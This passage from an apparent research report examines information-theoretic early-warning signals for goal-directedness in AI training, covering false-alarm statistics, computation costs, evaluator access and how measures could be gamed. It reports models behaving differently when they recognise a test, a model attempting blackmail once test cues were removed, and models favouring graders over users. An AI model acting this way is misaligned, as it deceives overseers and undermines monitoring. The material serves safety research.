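The interval is wide because neighbouring checkpoints are so similar. Nghiem and colleagues tested 468 checkpoints from only 36 training runs, with 13 checkpoints per run. If the errors at any two checkpoints in the same run had a correlation of 0.5, each run would provide about as much evidence as 13 / (1 + 12 × 0.5) = 1.9 independent checkpoints, and all 468 would provide about as much as 67. They allowed for this by using whole runs as the unit when calculating the interval. If a study treated every checkpoint as independent, its interval would be much too narrow.

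Correlation between checkpoints also means that ten false alarms might be a single episode that lasts for ten checkpoints and needs only one investigation, rather than ten separate episodes. If false alarms were fully independent, a 5% rate per checkpoint would produce at least one in almost every run of 200 checkpoints. Keeping the chance of any false alarm in a run to 5% would then require a rate of about 0.026% per checkpoint. A published false-alarm rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers say whether they counted checkpoints or runs.

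Studies that count runs usually have very few harmless ones. Howe's combined alarm gave no false alarms in ten blocked models in the trap language, but an alarm that goes off in 26% of harmless runs would still have a 5% chance of giving none in ten. With five harmless runs, an alarm with a 45% false-alarm rate would have the same chance.

### Choosing the threshold after seeing the answer

Using a signal as a warning requires a threshold for how large a change counts as an alarm. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) reports the usual trade-off, in which a low threshold gives earlier alarms but more false ones, while a high threshold misses some events or detects them late. It also calculates lead time only from runs in which the alarm worked. This convention is common and reasonable, but it can make a poor alarm look good. For example, an alarm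 that catches one event out of five, 10,000 steps early, has a lead time of 10,000 steps because the four missed events are not counted.

*Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) shows more openly than most papers how much depends on such choices. Its alarms go off when a signal rises three standard deviations above its average over an initial stretch of training, called the baseline window. The table shows two of the signals for one type of network. The Fourier signal measures how much the network's weights concentrate on a few frequencies. The false alarms come from five networks trained on random answers, so they had nothing to generalise.

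| Signal | Baseline window | Early alarms | False alarms | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier signal | 2,500 steps | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 10,000 steps |
| Fourier signal | 5,000 steps | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 7,500 steps |
| Fourier signal | 10,000 steps | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 2,500 steps |
| Gradient norm | 2,500 steps | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 9,000 steps |
| Gradient norm | 5,000 steps | 15 of 15 | 0 of 5 | 2,500 steps |

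The Fourier signal's alarm went off almost as soon as the baseline window ended, regardless of what the network did later. The window and the lead always add up to 12,500 steps, which is about when these networks grokked. An alarm set for a fixed time would have done just as well, so the early alarms and the lead alone make the signal look better than it is.

The last row is the only one of 63 combinations of signal, window and threshold with a perfect record. If each combination had a 5% chance of looking perfect by luck, and they were independent, the chance of finding at least one would be 96%. They are not independent, because they all use the same runs, so the real chance is hard to work out. The paper calls the result exploratory. The obvious next step is to test that combination, unchanged, on new runs, as Howe did with the induction alarm. That alarm passed on two new set-ups, with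 no false alarms in six blocked models, before it failed in the trap language.

Using an information measure involves many choices, such as which parts of the network to measure and which redundancy rule to apply. A researcher who tried a few options for each would soon have more than 63 combinations, and there is not yet any labelled onset of goal-directedness to test them on.

### When did the behaviour start?

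Measuring lead time also requires deciding when behaviour changed. This is easy for grokking, where accuracy jumps, but much harder when the change is gradual. Suppose a model gives no misaligned answers until step 100, and then the share rises by half a percentage point every ten steps. An alarm at step 200 is 100 steps late if the change is dated to the first misaligned answers, but 100 steps early if it is dated to when the share reaches 10%.

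| Share of misaligned answers that counts as onset | Onset | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | Step 160 | −40 steps |
| 6% | Step 220 | 20 steps |
| 10% | Step 300 | 100 steps |

The same alarm on the same run is late, slightly early or very early, depending on the threshold the researcher picked. A study could avoid this problem by reporting the lead time for several thresholds, or by comparing the signal's whole curve with the behaviour's.

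The behavioural curve is also hard to measure reliably. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that most studies of emergent misalignment use a few dozen questions at most, and that the measured share of misaligned answers depends on the questions, the model that judges the answers and the judge's cut-off scores. That share can also rise because fine-tuning has made a model less competent. They built a larger benchmark that scores eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, including deception, sycophancy and dangerous content. Models with almost the same overall share of misaligned answers often differed greatly in which kinds they showed. A signal could therefore move before one kind of misbehaviour and after another in the same run.

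This is a bigger problem for goal-directedness, which has no agreed behavioural score. A developer could date its onset by Everitt and colleagues' ratio or by the share of agents that cheat when a task is impossible, and the two dates might be quite different. It would be sensible to follow Domingues and colleagues, who score several behaviours separately, with harmless controls and a check on capability.

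Small behavioural tests can also miss rare misbehaviour. Rao and colleagues judged each checkpoint they tested on 400 answers, 50 for each of eight questions. If a model misbehaves once in every thousand answers, a test of that size will miss it 67% of the time, while a test with 10,000 answers would almost certainly detect it. A signal may therefore seem to move well before behaviour only because the test was too small to detect the behaviour earlier, and a larger test might give a developer the same warning.

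## What the methods cost and how easily they can be gamed

Calculating integrated information and synergy exactly is practical only for networks of a few on-off nodes. A frontier model has billions of parameters, and an early-warning system would have to repeat the calculation at every checkpoint. Researchers therefore use substitutes that require less computation, but each one leaves out something a developer might want to know.

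### Why exact calculations stop at a few units

Computing a network's Φ requires finding the cut that loses the least information, and the number of possible cuts grows faster than exponentially with the number of nodes. The number of pieces, or atoms, in a full information decomposition grows even faster as sources are added. With three sources, for example, one atom is the information that the first source has by itself and the other two have only jointly.

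| Units or sources | Ways to divide the units into parts (including not dividing them) | Atoms in a full decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 18 |
| 4 | 15 | 166 |
| 5 | 52 | 7,579 |
| 6 | 203 | 7,828,352 |

Riedl and Rosas consider the full decomposition intractable for six or more variables. Φ can be computed for slightly larger systems. *Optimizing Integrated Information with a Prior Guided Random Search Algorithm* (Garrido-Merchán and Sánchez-Cañizares, 2022) reports that the computing time for a common version of Φ grows as n × 53ⁿ, where n is the number of nodes. If a network of five nodes took one second, a network of ten would take about 26 years.

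Schossau, Adami and Hintze (2018), in *Information-theoretic Neuro-correlates Boost Evolution of Cognitive Systems*, say that computing Φ exactly is essentially infeasible for more than 24 nodes. Computing it for a roundworm with 302 neurons would require about 4.8 × 10⁴⁵⁷ cuts. Akbari, Sameti and colleagues (2026), in *Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs*, had to recalculate Φ throughout a training run and could do so for only three on-off units.

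### What the shortcuts leave out

| Shortcut | What it ignores |
|---|---|
| Use one fixed cut, with every node as its own part | Whether another cut loses less information |
| Look at units two at a time | Patterns that need three or more units |
| Summarise a group in one number | How much synergy and redundancy there is separately |
| Group neurons into clusters | Interactions inside each cluster |
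| Record only the strength of a unit's output | What the output represents |
| Train a network to estimate the measure | Nothing by design, but the size of its error is unknown |

The fixed cut gives atomic Φ, which Schossau and colleagues call a very good approximation. But in the maze experiment, it tracked fitness less closely than Φ of the main complex did.

Measuring synergy only between pairs of units can miss it completely. Suppose three units behave like fair coin flips, and a fourth outputs 1 whenever an odd number of them are 1. The three together determine the output, but any two of them carry no information about it. The synergistic core in language models comes from pairs of attention heads, so it reflects only the simplest kind of synergy.

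Summary numbers fail differently. Besides O-information, which shows only the balance between synergy and redundancy, Riedl and Rosas describe a score for a signal V that belongs to the whole system:

Ψ = I(V : V′) − Σ I(Xₖ : V′),

where Xₖ is the state of part k and a prime marks the next time step. A positive score indicates synergy, but redundancy can hide it. Suppose V consists of two independent bits that never change. Five parts each hold a copy of one bit, and the other bit is the XOR of two further parts. V carries 2 bits about its own next value. The five copies subtract 5 bits and the XOR parts subtract nothing, so Ψ is −3, even though one of the two bits is entirely synergistic.

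The empowerment estimator EELMA subtracts one learned score from another, and Song and colleagues point out that each score contains an error. The errors disappear only with perfect training and an unlimited number of observations to compare, so some bias can remain in practice. A constant bias would be harmless for an alarm based on trends, but the bias may change from one checkpoint to the next because EELMA learns from each agent's own records.

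### Rival definitions and too few samples

Different definitions of synergy can give different trends as well as different levels. Suppose the target consists of two coin flips, A and B. At an early checkpoint, two attention heads both carry A. By a later checkpoint, one carries A and the other carries B.

| Rule for redundancy | Synergy early | Synergy later |
|---|---|---|
| The smaller of the two single-source amounts | 0 bits | 1 bit |
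| Only information that is the same in both sources | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The later checkpoint is like the two separate coins, where the common "smaller amount" rule also finds one bit of synergy. An alarm based on that rule would go off because two heads had divided up their work. Riedl and Rosas report that many of the definitions agree in practical cases, but they still recommend choosing one for reasons specific to the problem and checking whether the result holds under others.

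Estimates of mutual information from limited data can be too high. Suppose you record 1,000 steps from two unrelated groups of neurons, and each group has so many possible states that none occurs twice. Each recorded state of the first group then appears with exactly one state of the second, so knowing one seems to tell you the other. Estimating mutual information from simple counts gives log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, when the true value is zero.

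This can create a false trend. If training makes an agent's activity more varied, more of its states will occur only once in a record of the same length, and the estimate can rise even if the true value doesn't. Researchers can shuffle the records to break any real link, repeat the calculation, and subtract the result from the original estimate. That removes most of the 10 bits in this example, but it can't recover real dependence that the sample was too small to show.

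### What a reading costs

All the methods require running the agent, which is probably the largest expense. Song and colleagues put the extra cost of training EELMA on the web tasks at about 5% of the cost of collecting the agents' trajectories, the records of what they saw and did. If the agent's runs at one checkpoint cost $10,000, estimating empowerment would add about $500. A developer who is already testing the agent at that checkpoint would pay only this small extra amount, while others would have to pay for the runs too. The benchmark also had too few tasks for a good estimate, so Song and colleagues had a language model write more. Their estimates stabilized after about half of the data, which suggests that some savings are possible.

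Behavioural test suites need people to design tasks and decide what counts as success, which Song and colleagues describe as labour-intensive. Everitt and colleagues' ratio also requires retesting each skill at every checkpoint.

An ordinary computer can train a linear probe quickly, since a probe on a layer with 5,000 activations has only 5,001 numbers to adjust. Producing the labels may take much more work. Pairwise synergy needs no labels, and a model with 1,000 attention heads has a manageable 499,500 pairs. Extending the calculation to groups of three would mean about 166 million groups.

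Nobody seems to have compared the resources these methods require on the same frontier agent. The least demanding methods probably add little work to the tests a developer already runs, while the exact versions of Φ and synergy are probably infeasible to compute on any budget.

### Who can measure a frontier checkpoint

Anyone can download the checkpoints of a small public model such as Pythia, but outsiders need a developer's permission to study those of a frontier model. Developers have given some access before. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes giving testers early checkpoints and letting several organisations read models' reasoning. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating developers provided their most capable internal models, along with their raw reasoning.

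In a July 2026 assessment listed in its *Scheming research*, Apollo Research compared GPT-5.6 Sol with pre-release checkpoints on strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. These are behavioural properties, not information measures.

Behavioural tests have also found the kind of trend that an early warning is meant to detect. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier joint work with OpenAI showing that models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning progresses.

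In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outsiders much more access. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic said embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's and could observe training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access". If the companies fully keep these promises, outsiders could record activations at many checkpoints, see what training happened between them, and perhaps run matched controls.

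The arrangements that followed are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, lists Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first assessors. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Access or task | What it could mean for the measures |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Sampling checkpoints, plus training records, from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Enough for behavioural tests and possibly empowerment |
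| Apollo Research | Selected training checkpoints, training data and tools for independent tests | Enough for behavioural trends, and for internal measures if the tools expose activations |
| Goodfire | Analysing model internals and monitoring training runs | The best fit for R, synergy and probes |
| Transluce | Reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Little direct use for tracking training |

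Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish findings. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports complaints that the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal messages and that few assessors can talk to staff. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

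Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes METR's view that independent experiments would ideally come with employee-level access to code and infrastructure, including training code. An outsider would need similar access to train two versions of an agent that differ in persistence but not in skill, since being able to sample from finished checkpoints isn't enough.

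### Rewarding a measure on purpose

Access matters less if a developer can manipulate the reading at will. Two studies deliberately used information measures as rewards, though neither did so to fool an alarm.

Schossau and colleagues returned to the animats that catch small blocks and avoid large ones. They rewarded performance together with one of eight measures:

fitness = 1.1^(performance) × (measure / its maximum + 1).

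Raising the measure from zero to its maximum doubles the fitness. If performance is the number of correct decisions, this has the same effect on fitness as about seven more correct decisions out of 80. The study included 128 experiments of 10,000 generations for each measure.

Rewarding R or atomic Φ helped the animats evolve faster and reach higher average performance. This is because a mutation may improve memory before the animat has any use for it, and ordinary selection can lose that mutation by chance. A reward for R preserves it until another mutation puts the memory to use. Rewarding predictive information made perfect performance rarer, and in the block game it did not raise predictive information.

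The researchers then rewarded each measure alone, which raised its value as expected. In a second task, where the agents had to produce random-looking sequences, only rewarding atomic Φ had a measurable effect on performance, and that effect was very small. So evolution can raise these measures without much improving an agent's performance, and an alarm based on them could not distinguish that increase from a meaningful one.

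The success with R also complicates its use as an alarm, because developers have a reason to train on any measure that makes agents learn faster when rewarded. Song and colleagues similarly warn that developers could use empowerment to make agents more effective, and that optimising it could encourage gaming or unsafe exploration.

Akbari and colleagues rewarded a language model for measures based on integrated information theory, a theory that links consciousness to Φ. They reduced the numbers representing each token to a few on-off units and counted how often each pattern followed another. The reward based on Φ brought no clear benefit, so they switched to a simpler quantity called intrinsic information. For a pattern that follows the present one with probability p, it is roughly

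p × log₂(p / p̄),

where p̄ is the pattern's average probability across all starting points. If p̄ is 0.25, a pattern with p = 0.5 scores 0.5 bits and one with p = 0.9 scores 1.66 bits. The reward therefore favours text in which each step strongly predicts its neighbours.

They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, on maths problems, adding this reward to one for correct answers. The table gives the model's average answer length in tokens, then its accuracy.

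| Training | MATH-500 (maths) | Countdown (number puzzles) | GPQA (science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,831; 89% | 1,189; 30% | 5,753; 17% |
| Correct answers only | 2,930; 90% | 2,283; 37% | 5,172; 40% |
| With intrinsic information, 4 units | 2,248; 89% | 1,078; 35% | 3,988; 23% |
| With intrinsic information, 5 units | 2,059; 89% | 1,068; 30% | 4,846; 23% |

Answers became up to 31% shorter than the original model's, with no loss of accuracy. But the model seems to have learned much less than it would have without the extra reward, since training on correct answers alone brought GPQA accuracy to 40%. The model's choice of words also became more predictable. Akbari and colleagues don't report how much intrinsic information itself rose, so the study doesn't show how easily training can change the measure.

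The effect also depended on how patterns were counted. In preliminary tests on easier problems, counting them within each answer separately shortened answers by about 60% and lowered accuracy. Counting them across all the answers in a training batch made answers about 5% longer than the comparison model's.

A measure could be gamed if training kept it low while the agent became more goal-directed. Neither study tested whether this can happen, because both rewarded higher values of the measures.

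### Pressure that nobody intended

Training can change a measure even when the reward doesn't include it. Akbari and colleagues' results suggest a link between concise answers and intrinsic information. If the link works in both directions, a developer who trains an agent to give shorter answers to save money could change the agent's measured intrinsic information without changing what it pursues.

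Longer reasoning could also lower synergy. Riedl and Rosas suggest that when a model writes out its reasoning, it turns a difficult combination of facts into a series of easier steps, so they predict that reasoning models will show less synergy inside the network at each step. If they are right, an agent could plan further ahead while its synergy falls, because more of the planning would happen in text. A developer could test this conjecture by comparing versions of one model with different amounts of reasoning.

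Probes have the same weakness, because training that uses a probe's output can teach the model to store the information in a form the probe doesn't detect.

### A model that recognises the test

A model can also make a reading misleading without any change to its parameters, by behaving differently when it thinks it is being tested. Developers call recognising a test "evaluation awareness". As training went on, OpenAI's o3 said much more often that it was being tested. The o3 figures are a poor guide to how often a 2026 frontier agent recognises tests, because newer models have replaced o3 and a model may recognise a test without saying so.

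Even a moderate rise can reverse a trend. Suppose an agent never misbehaves when it recognises a test.

| | Early checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour when it doesn't recognise a test | 10% | 12% |
| Tests it recognises | 2% | 20% |
| Misbehaviour the tester sees | 9.8% | 9.6% |

The agent has become worse, but the tests show a slight improvement.

There is evidence that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to attempt blackmail after Anthropic's researchers removed the directions for words that suggested a test. Removing them may have had other effects on the model, but the result makes good behaviour in an obvious test less reassuring.

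Information measures have this problem too. Empowerment is calculated from the agent's actions, so an agent that leaves a password alone during a test will get a lower score. R and synergy are calculated from activations, which may be harder for an agent to control but still depend on what it is doing at the time. If the agent doesn't plan a break-in during the test, its activations may contain no trace of one.

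Developers could reduce the problem by computing the measures on records of ordinary training and internal use, where the agent would have less reason to think it was being tested. METR's agreement with OpenAI includes training records, which could make this possible for empowerment. For R and synergy, someone would also need to save the activations or run the model over the records again.

### Would a measure that nobody trains on be safer?

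Developers can still end up selecting models that a measure misses even if they keep the measure out of training, and how often this happens depends on how well their repairs work. Suppose a developer retrains from an earlier checkpoint each time the measure flags a model, and the measure misses a remaining goal 10% of the time but never gives a false alarm. If each retraining has a 50% chance of removing the goal, 9% of the models that finally pass will still have it, compared with 66% if the chance is only 5%.

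A developer could use one measure during development and keep another for a final check. The second would have to be quite different from the first, because optimizing for one measure can distort a related one. When Schossau and colleagues selected for either R or atomic Φ alone, the other tended to rise too.

Outside evaluators would be well placed to hold a reserve measure. They could choose it themselves, run it on checkpoints the developer had already selected, and withhold the details until afterwards. They would need independence as well as access. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, although both companies disputed parts of that account. Under the November terms that thezvi quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information from its reports,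 but cannot request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable.

Even a secret measure would gradually lose its value if the developer kept seeing its results, so evaluators would have to use it sparingly. That would make it hard to take a reading at every checkpoint.
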